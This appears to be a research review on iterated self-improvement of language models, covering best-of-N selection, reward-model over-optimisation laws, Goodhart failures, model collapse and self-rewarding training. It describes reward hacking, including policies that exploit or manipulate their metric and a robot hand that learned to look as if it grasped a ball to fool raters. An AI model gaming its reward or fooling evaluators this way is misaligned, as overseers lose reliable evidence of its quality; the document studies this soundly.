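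Current evidence suggests that models often lose rare solutions during training, but that this loss is avoidable. Most of the evidence comes from online methods that also penalise wrong answers, so it applies only indirectly to a loop that trains a model to imitate correct ones. Repeated sampling also can't prove that a base model lacks a solution, because a few more attempts might have found it.

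### The generation-verification gap

When no answer key exists, the model or another judge has to decide which answers are good. Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as

gap = quality after selection − quality before selection,

where quality is the true average score of the answers, such as the share that are correct. An exact check gives the largest possible gap. On the counting problem with a solve rate of 0.375, selection raises accuracy to 1, a gap of 0.625. If the model never solves a problem, even a perfect check has nothing to select and the gap is zero.

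With an imperfect judge, the gap can close while many answers are still wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, 30% contain errors it can detect, and 20% contain errors it can't. Rejecting the detectable errors raises accuracy to 0.5/0.7, or 71%. If fine-tuning reproduces these answers exactly, the next round doesn't improve accuracy, because the model accepts all the remaining errors.

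Song and colleagues observed such a limit when Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged their own answers on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models didn't take noticeably longer. In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than expected from the gap, but only because they had learned the required answer format, so benchmark scores can overstate self-improvement.

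Larger models benefit more from a single round, relative to their room for improvement. Song and colleagues measure this with a relative gap, which divides each problem's gap by the distance to a perfect score. When Qwen-1.5 models reasoned in writing and then gave a yes/no verdict, the relative gap was about zero for the smallest model and 22% for the largest. However, the 14-billion-parameter model had a smaller relative gap than the 7-billion-parameter model.

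The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, it was below one percentage point for the Qwen-2 models, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Sudoku should suit self-improvement better, since checking a finished grid is easier than solving one. On 4 × 4 puzzles, selection raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model from 8.8% to 25.8%, but smaller models gained nothing, since easier checking helps only if the model can do it.

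*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses the gap to explain how a reward model can help even when it learns from the same human preferences as the policy. In theory, the reward model adds no information, and the paper proves that training directly on the preferences gives the same result under ideal conditions, with equally flexible reward models and policies. But in a summarisation experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, summaries from the directly trained model won 49.7% of comparisons with human-written ones. The figure was 56.1% after training on the best and worst of 25 newly sampled summaries per prompt, as ranked by the reward model.

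The proposed explanation is that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them, so a model can learn it from less data. Selection then limits the search to policies that do well under this rule. The gain comes from making better use of the same preferences, which is consistent with a loop that improves for a few rounds and then stalls.

### Self-improvement as sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes how a model might improve without an outside judge through sharpening, which shifts the model towards the answers it is most certain of, as measured by a "self-reward". One possible self-reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole answer. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each round squares the probabilities and rescales the results. The probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one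 round, and 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two.

If the most probable answer is right, sharpening raises accuracy from 50% to 87%. If the right answer is one that started with a probability of 0.3, sharpening lowers accuracy from 30% to 11%. Sharpening therefore helps only where the model is more certain of better answers, and it reduces variety by design.

Users could get a similar effect without training by searching for the model's most probable answer, but this takes a lot of computation. Always choosing the most probable next token takes less but can miss that answer. For example, a model might start with A with probability 0.6 and then continue in one of two equally likely ways, or start with B with probability 0.4 and have only one possible continuation. Choosing token by token then produces an answer starting with A, which has probability 0.3, although the answer starting with B has probability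 0.4. Training on selected answers does the search once, so that the model can later produce such answers directly.

On this account, a model can improve without new information because it may contain knowledge that it rarely expresses in a single attempt. Song and colleagues cite a proof that fine-tuning on selected answers is an optimal way to sharpen a model under certain coverage conditions. Selecting answers with an exact check can do more than sharpen, because it can promote a correct answer that the model gives a low probability, provided the model generates it at least once.

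### Model collapse under selection

Model collapse is the decline of a model trained repeatedly on its own output. Without selection, sampling removes rare answers at random, as in the geometry example, but it affects good and bad answers alike, so accuracy doesn't rise on average. Variety disappears, and errors in fitting the data can build up. Song and colleagues cite several studies that found this decline, along with work suggesting that a reliable verifier can prevent it.

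Selection changes this prediction because it pushes the model in a particular direction. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that if people select the outputs used for retraining, the model comes to optimise their preferences. With a graded metric, the highest-scoring answers come to dominate. A pass/fail check removes wrong answers, but which correct methods survive depends on chance. In either case, the metric can improve while variety is lost.

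*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) demonstrates this loss of variety on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Aeroplanes were the preferred class, and their share of the output grew as the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on selected images. The model did well by the selection criterion, but it would have been a failure for someone who wanted all ten classes.

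Mixing original data into each round limits the loss of variety. If 20% of every training set comes from human solutions, and 20% of those use coordinates, at least 4% of the training set uses coordinates, whatever happens to the model's own solutions. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, real images also kept the output closer to the original distribution, but a limited amount of real data didn't protect the model when attackers had manipulated the selection.

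These predictions assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies what happens when users' tastes change in response to the model's output. It identifies preference drift and a collapse of diversity as the main risks, and gives a method for choosing the reference data and how much of it to mix in. The experiments used small image generators and GPT-2, so they support the mechanism but don't show how quickly it would affect a large language model whose users select its answers.

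## How selection on an imperfect metric goes wrong

If a metric's scores contain errors, the highest-scoring answer in a batch is often one whose score is too high. Economists call this effect the winner's curse. When several firms bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the winner is usually a firm that has overestimated the field's value. In best-of-N selection, the winner's curse makes the answers seem to have improved more than they have. Other kinds of error in the metric can make the answers worse.

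### How much of the gain is real

Let an answer's metric score be the sum of two parts:

metric = quality + noise,

where quality means how well the answer meets the true objective. Both parts vary from answer to answer, independently of each other, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0. Gao and colleagues prove that an answer with metric score m then has an expected quality of

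m × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from the metric. In general, this slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the metric. Here the noise is independent of quality, so the covariance is simply Var(quality).

If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of the winner's metric score is quality and half is luck. The winner of a batch of 16 has an average metric score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality. With a perfect metric, the winner's quality would average 1.77. Four exact rounds of best-of-16, which select as hard as a single best-of-65,536, would raise the metric score to about 6.1 and quality to about 3.0.

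Selecting on a noisier metric produces a larger measured gain. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs averages 3.95 on the metric but only 0.79 in quality, so only a fifth of the gain is real. Developers therefore can't judge a metric by how much its scores rise.

The fraction is positive as long as quality varies, so a higher metric score always means a higher expected quality. Noise of this kind makes selection less effective, but it can't make quality fall, however large N is. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, so their reward models must also have made errors of another kind.

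### Errors that make answers worse

Gao and colleagues discuss these errors using Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart failures. The winner's curse is regressional Goodhart in this classification, and the other three categories are extremal, causal and adversarial.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection produces replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, quality might rise with length up to 300 words and then fall, while every reply in the training data had fewer than 200 words. Longer replies were better within that range, so the reward model learned to give them higher scores. As selection lengthens the policy's replies from 100 words towards 300, both the score and the quality rise. As further selection lengthens them towards 500 words, the score keeps rising but the quality falls. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in other experiments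 write very long replies even when short ones would have been better.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a metric rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, well-informed replies may tend to be longer because they have more to report, but padding a reply doesn't make it better informed. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to look much like the winner's curse in their data, since selecting for such a feature mostly wastes effort. Selecting for it would lower quality only if the feature itself did harm, as padding does when it hides the answer.

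In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the metric. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

### When extreme errors are common

Even errors that are independent of quality can stop selection from improving quality if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t above 0. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed because their probability falls much faster with size.

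Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good, with a quality of 1, and the rest have a quality of 0. The metric scores each answer as its quality plus an error that is never negative and doesn't depend on quality. The chance that the error is at least x is 1/(1 + x)² in a heavy-tailed version and e^(−x²) in a light-tailed one. The developers keep every answer whose score reaches a threshold, as in ReST.

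| Threshold | Share of kept answers that are good, heavy-tailed errors | Share of kept answers that are good, light-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 23% |
| 2 | 20% | 69% |
| 3 | 16% | 94% |
| 10 | 12% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 10% | nearly 100% |

To reach the threshold, a bad answer's error must be larger by 1 than a good answer's. If errors are light-tailed and the threshold is 3, the larger error is 148 times less likely, so nearly all the answers that pass are good. If errors are heavy-tailed and the threshold is 100, the larger error is only 2% less likely, so passing depends almost entirely on luck.

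Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under somewhat stronger conditions on the errors, the expected quality of the selected answers returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. But if the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

Heavy tails also make a small KL divergence less reassuring. In the heavy-tailed example, an error of at least 999 occurs in one in a million of the base model's answers. A policy that gave such answers 1% of the time would raise the average metric score by about 20 with almost no change in quality, and its KL divergence from the base model would be only 0.08 nats. A policy that gave answers with errors of at least 99,999 once in 10,000 times could achieve the same rise with a divergence of about 0.001 nats.

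One round of best-of-N can't amplify such rare errors much, because it makes an answer at most N times more likely. With best-of-16, a one-in-a-million error appears in at most one winner in 62,500. After four rounds, if the model learns to match the distribution of winners exactly each time, the error could appear in about 6% of answers.

To see whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret, but such strings are a poor stand-in for what a chatbot writes. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one in 1% of its answers would diverge from the chatbot by 13.35 nats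 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

These results, from only two models, suggest that the errors are light-tailed. The proof that light tails are harmless also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. Heavy tails could cause over-optimisation, but nobody has shown that they do in these reward models. Metrics with a fixed range, such as ReST's scale from 0 to 1, rule out heavy tails.

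### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurements of over-optimisation. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true objective. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher in each pair as better. The researchers held out 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy then answered a broad range of instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest out of N.

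As N increased, the average gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. A simple formula describes the curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold score over the base model and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results accurately. This makes the formula more credible than one fitted to all the data afterwards.

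They also trained policies with PPO and found a slightly different law:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

with its own values of α and β. Here ln d grows more slowly than d, so quality declines more gradually after the peak.

One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23. That answer's gold score was 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the reward model scored one about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but that answer's gold score was −0.34. The larger batch was more likely to contain an answer that the reward model overrated.

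At N = 30,000 the winner was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are much less regular than averages. This one also shows the limits of the gold model, which scored the pothole answer above the sponge. The experiments measure only how far the smaller reward models depart from the gold model, so they don't show how far the gold model departs from what people want.

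Larger reward models allowed more selection before quality fell, and β decreased smoothly as their size increased. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although fewer than about 2,000 gave almost no improvement over chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas using 8,000 different ones gave substantially better results.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one. Their 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also about the same.

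The reward models' own scores grew roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues suggest that the winner's curse explains why α is smaller than the slope of these scores, and that the β term comes mainly from extremal Goodhart. This is an interpretation, because they didn't test whether answers outside the training data caused the fall.

### A worked curve over four rounds

The best-of-N formula gives the point at which quality peaks. The slope of R is α − 2βd, which is zero at

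d = α/(2β).

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain over the base model is α²/(4β). It falls back to the base model's level at d = α/β, which is twice the value of d at the peak and four times the KL divergence.

Since d² is the KL divergence, the formula subtracts a loss proportional to the divergence from a gain proportional to its square root, so the loss must eventually exceed the gain. The table shows this for exact rounds of best-of-16, with illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

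| Rounds | KL from base model (nats) | d | Gain (αd) | Loss (βd²) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7.32 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 1.83 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 10.09 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 2.52 | 0.65 |

Quality peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, during the second round. The first round achieves most of the possible improvement, the second adds a little, and the third leaves the model slightly worse than it was after the first. If the metric's score keeps growing roughly in proportion to d, as in the experiments, developers who watch only that score will see an improvement after every round.

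A better reward model, with β halved to 0.125, would double the peak gain to 2 and move the peak to 16 nats, which takes about six rounds to reach.

Applying the law to repeated rounds is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues selected answers from a fixed policy and never fine-tuned a model on the winners. If fine-tuning reproduced the winners' distribution exactly, the fourth round would match best-of-65,536. That is just beyond the largest N they tested, so the law should still hold approximately. But real fine-tuning is inexact and can change the policy in ways unrelated to the metric.

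Gao and colleagues found that quality needed a much larger KL divergence to rise and then fall with PPO than with best-of-N, and that it peaked at a higher level. The two methods looked more alike when compared by the reward model's score instead of the divergence. Quality in a real loop may therefore peak at a different distance from the initial model than the table shows, even with the same reward model.

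### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO, even though DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons and has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using seven settings that let the policy move different distances from its starting point. GPT-4 judged whether the summaries were better than those in the dataset.

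As the KL divergence grew, summaries improved at first and then got worse. With the looser settings, the largest models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and declined almost immediately.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried two variants of DPO with different loss functions. SLiC, which stops widening the gap between the better and worse answers once it reaches a set margin, behaved much like DPO. IPO, which penalises gaps either narrower or wider than the margin, controlled the drift better. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation.

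Gao and colleagues' law for PPO fitted the win rates, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

Without a reward model, the errors arise because the comparisons don't determine how probable unrated answers should be. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B change relative to each other. A policy that gives A and B half the probability each minimises the loss, but so can one that almost always answers C. Real datasets leave nearly all possible answers unrated. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO and both variants moved probability onto sequences that the data didn't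 cover.

Part of the problem was that the models, especially the smallest, learned to favour length. But adjusting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A policy's accuracy at ranking the answers in a pair by their probabilities was also only weakly related to the quality of its summaries, so developers couldn't use it to decide when to stop.

GPT-4's judgements are themselves a metric. The experiments also used fixed sets of comparisons, whereas iterative DPO adds new ones, which could delay the decline. The results still show that removing the reward model from the loop doesn't by itself prevent over-optimisation.

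### How much selection the data can support

More comparisons should allow harder selection, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds about ln M, further selection has nothing reliable to work with.

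Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model contains a large set of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Aouad and colleagues note that this is close to a model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, also from 2026, in which an agent pursuing an objective over many possible outcomes is very likely to perform catastrophically.

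Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain over a policy that ignores the rewards can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof has two parts. The first considers the KL divergence alone. For any positive number t, the gain is at most

K/t + tσ²/2.

This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). It applies even to a policy that knows every true reward.

The second part uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best of n normal rewards exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln n) on average, and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives the ln(1 + 2pM) term.

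With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the data term is 6.4 nats and the gain can't exceed 3.58σ. Exact best-of-16 passes a divergence of 6.4 nats during its third round. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise the data term to 8.7 nats, but it would raise the limit on the gain by only 17%, to 4.17σ.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a constant factor of these limits. The policy takes about √(2M) answers, or 775 when M is 300,000, and compares every pair. It then chooses the highest-ranked answers that are relevant to the prompt, as far as K allows. When comparisons are noisy, it ranks each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, which works nearly as well when M is large.

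Under the formula, quality has an upper limit but never declines as selection gets harder. The proof assumes a metric that gives each answer the average true reward implied by the data, so the policy's expected metric score always equals its expected quality. Selecting harder on such a metric can waste effort but can't lower quality on average. Selecting harder on a real reward model can lower it, because the model may give high scores to answers about which its data contain no information.

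Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any N.

For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, and one based on ln M explained 99.0%. Curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. The √ln M curve also fitted the larger reward models well, explaining 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation. When random errors changed about a third of the labels, the fits were slightly worse, at around 95% to 96%.

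The experiments strongly support slow growth with M, but √ln M and ln M are hard to tell apart over this range, and ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues chose N by looking at the gold scores, which developers can't do in practice. They tested only how the peak depends on M, without training a policy or asking people to judge the answers.

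### What happens with real translation metrics

Machine translation provides evidence from metrics that developers use. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 translations of each sentence and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score. COMET-QE is a neural network trained on human ratings, and it needs no reference translation. The researchers then scored the selected translations with other metrics, including BLEU, which matches words, and BLEURT, another neural network trained on human ratings.

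| Test set | COMET-QE | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, WMT15 | 13.5 → 39.1 | 35.6 → 30.0 | 68.1 → 66.2 |
| English–German, WMT16 | 42.0 → 53.8 | 35.5 → 31.5 | 75.9 → 75.9 |
| English–French, IWSLT2017 | 21.7 → 38.3 | 41.5 → 42.5 | 73.3 → 74.0 |
| English–German, IWSLT2017 | 38.3 → 50.0 | 32.8 → 32.3 | 74.8 → 75.6 |

The COMET-QE score rose sharply every time, but BLEU and BLEURT gave mixed evidence of whether the translations had improved. Both fell on the first test set. A lower BLEU score alone is weak evidence of worse translations, because a good translation may use different words from the reference. The fall in BLEURT is more worrying, though BLEURT rose on both IWSLT2017 sets.

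Ramos and colleagues also used COMET-QE as the reward for training with PPO. On the first test set, this raised the COMET-QE score to only 17.7, while BLEU rose slightly to 36.3 and BLEURT stayed at 68.1. PPO may have avoided harm because it optimised the metric much less. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened if PPO had raised the score to 39.1.

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested many more metrics and added human ratings. For 14 language pairs, Gemini 1.0 Pro, a large Google model, generated 128 translations of each sentence. One test compared the translation that MetricX-QE rated best with the output of greedy decoding.

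| Metric used to judge the result | Greedy decoding | Best of 128 by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 17.6 |

The apparent improvement was largest on the metric that chose the translations and next largest on MetricX, its close relative. Scores rose modestly on XCOMET-XXL, which belongs to a different family of neural metrics, and fell on BLEURT and BLEU. Kovacs and colleagues, using other metrics, also found that selection raised scores more on metrics similar to the one used for selection than on dissimilar ones.

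Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The same person rated every translation of a given passage, so differences in strictness between raters couldn't affect the comparison. Overall, selection with a single metric did no better than greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that selecting this way favours fluent but inaccurate translations.

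When they instead chose the translation with the best average rank across several metrics, the raters found significantly fewer or less serious errors than with greedy decoding. So the 128 samples did include better translations, but selecting by a single metric had not reliably found them.

Earlier studies cited by Kovacs and colleagues found that people preferred translations selected using a single metric, and human raters scored every version of ReST above the supervised model. Selection by one metric can therefore improve translations, but a higher score on that metric is poor evidence of improvement. Scores on a second metric with similar weaknesses may also be misleading.

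This also affects how much to trust the gold-model experiments. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both the gold model and the smaller reward models, and they warn that correlations between reward models may make their setting unlike the real one. If the models shared some errors, the gold score would keep rising on answers that people would reject. Human-judged quality could then peak earlier than the gold score does.

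## How the error builds up over rounds

Gao and colleagues applied best-of-N selection once to a fixed policy. In iterated training, each round after the first starts from a policy that earlier rounds have already changed. The outcome therefore also depends on whether developers leave the metric unchanged between rounds, retrain it on fresh labels, or let the model being trained judge its own answers.

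### A fixed metric repeats its mistakes

Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to replies that cite an invented source, and 1% of the base model's replies do so. A batch of 16 replies has a 15% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶) of containing at least one such reply, in which case one is selected. If fine-tuning reproduces the selected replies exactly, 15% of the new model's replies cite an invented source. The share rises to 92% (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) after the second round and almost 100% after the third.

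The fault spreads this fast because the reward model makes the same mistake every time. A careless human rater might also give top marks to 1% of replies by accident, but the mistakes would differ from round to round. The overrated replies would have nothing in common for the language model to learn, and similar replies would have no advantage in the next batch.

Exact rounds only change how often the model gives answers it could already write. With real fine-tuning, a network trained on slightly longer replies than usual may also learn to write replies longer than any in the batch. The reward model then scores text unlike its training data, where its errors may be larger. Gulcehre and colleagues suspected something similar in their translation experiments.

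A fixed metric doesn't always cause this much trouble. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen judge as a control in experiments on answering safely. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, a frozen copy of the initial model judged them, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs. By GPT-5's ratings, answer quality rose from 89.9% to 91.5% over three rounds. The frozen judge agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of answers at the start, and this share stayed the same as the policy changed, so training had not moved the policy towards answers that the judge got wrong more often. These three rounds are a much milder test than repeated best-of-16 against a graded reward model.

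### New labels at each stage

Developers can limit the damage by collecting new labels on the latest policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their law for PPO to predict how much this should help. If the policy covers a total distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, every stage adds

(d/k) × [α − β ln(d/k)]

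to the true reward. The k stages together give

d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

so retraining adds βd ln k. With illustrative values of α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 30, the true reward is 4.5 with one reward model, 9.7 with two and 14.9 with four. Each doubling of k adds the same 5.2.

Retraining doesn't affect the αd term, which reflects the winner's curse. New labels bring the reward model's training data closer to what the policy now writes, but a noisy reward model still overrates some of those answers.

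The prediction assumes that α and β are the same for every reward model and that distances add up, so that four stages of 7.5 make 30. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how the KL divergence grew in their PPO runs. They expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. In this example, 30 stages would each cover a distance of 1, where the β term is zero. With more than 30 stages, the β term would become a gain instead of a loss.

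In exact best-of-N training, the total distance d is less than the sum of the distances from each round. A second round of best-of-16 raises d from 1.35 to 2.13, while the sum would be 2.71. A rough alternative is to calculate the gain αd from the total distance and, for each new reward model, subtract β times only the 1.84 nats of its own round. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, as in the earlier worked curve, the penalty is 0.46 per round.

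| Rounds of best-of-16 | Quality with one reward model | Quality with a new one each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 1.29 |

Retraining raises peak quality from 1.00 to 1.34 and moves the peak from the second round to the fourth. Quality still falls eventually, because each round adds less than the one before but does the same harm. This calculation assumes that a new reward model can't undo harm from earlier rounds, which may be too pessimistic, since the new model's training data include the harmful answers.

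### Four rounds with retrained reward models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels, then optimised the policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most variants eight times.

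In the first round, the policy's gold score became negative once its KL divergence from the initial policy passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive beyond that point for all three ways of choosing the reward model's training data, as long as each round restarted from the initial policy.

Pooling the labels from every round worked best of the three methods, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Using a sample of constant size from all rounds worked slightly better than using only the latest labels. Ensuring that the sample covered every instruction exactly once made little difference.

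Pooling gave the fourth reward model about 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of its advantage came from having more data. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. But the variant trained on only the latest labels never had more than 1,000 and still did much better than the first round. Labelling the current policy's answers therefore seems to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

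Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models instead of their training data, which would avoid training on an ever-larger dataset. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights gave no significant gain over using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

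Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the initial policy every time was the most reliable. When each round instead continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, which left the policy with too little variety to improve. Starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's starting and final weights gave steady improvement, but runs that had over-optimised badly still did not recover. A better reward model in a later round may therefore not be enough to repair a policy that has already over-optimised.

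Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The average scores showed only part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full range of scores from the reward model and the gold model, the mismatch grew again at large KL divergences in every round.

### What carries over to best-of-N training

Pooling labels and collecting them on the latest policy's answers should also help a best-of-N loop, because both improve the reward model, whatever method then trains the policy. The KL distances measured with PPO don't apply to best-of-N, because PPO uses far more KL divergence for the same effect. The benefit of pooling was clearest between 50 and 200 nats, while four exact rounds of best-of-16 cover only 10 nats.

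Restarting also works differently in PPO than in the best-of-N loop. After a restart, PPO generates new answers from the initial policy, so only the reward model carries anything over from earlier rounds. In the best-of-N loop, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model doesn't undo the earlier selection, because the latest policy still writes the answers that the copy is trained on. To get the reset that worked for Wolf and colleagues, developers would have to sample from the base model again after retraining the reward model. They could then run several rounds before the next reset.

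The experiment also assumes perfect labels, because the gold model defines what counts as better. People sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the labellers make the same mistake in every round, each retrained reward model learns it, so the metric stays wrong in the same way.

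### A model that scores its own answers

In self-rewarding training, the model that writes the answers also scores them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, hoped that the model would get better at scoring as it got better at answering, whereas a frozen reward model can't improve during training.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of judging. A baseline model had written the judgements, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the replies as people had. In each round, the model wrote four replies to every new prompt. It scored each reply three times, from 0 to 5, for qualities such as relevance and clarity, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to a prompt. The first self-judged round used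 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

GPT-4 compared the resulting models on 256 test prompts. The model after the first self-judged round won 55.5% of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 11.7%. The next model won 47.7% of comparisons with that one and lost 12.5%. On a separate benchmark, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Yuan and colleagues report that the model also became better at judging. It didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and they concluded that the training mainly helped it make better use of its existing knowledge.

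These results cover only two self-judged rounds, and the process didn't rely entirely on the model's own judgments. The researchers used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop training. GPT-4 may have rewarded style as well as substance.

### How writer and judge can drift together

Because the writer and the judge share the same weights, training on answers also changes the judge. Zhu and colleagues analyse one small training step. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss for answering and g_j the gradient of the loss for judging. Then

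change in judging loss ≈ −(step size) × (g_a · g_j).

If the dot product is positive, a step that improves the answers also improves the judge. If the judge's mistakes distort g_a enough to make the product negative, the same step makes the judge worse, and the next round's training data will contain more mistakes. This describes a single step and doesn't prove that a whole run will collapse.

Zhu and colleagues tested how accurate the judge has to be by flipping some of its correct verdicts in the training data. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the safety task, where answer quality started at 89.9% in every run. Agreement is how often the judge's verdicts matched GPT-5's on the model's own answers.

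| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no verdicts flipped) | 92.2% |
| 80.6% | 90.2% |
| about 76% | 83.8% |
| 72.1% | 76.6% |
| about 34% | 55.6% |
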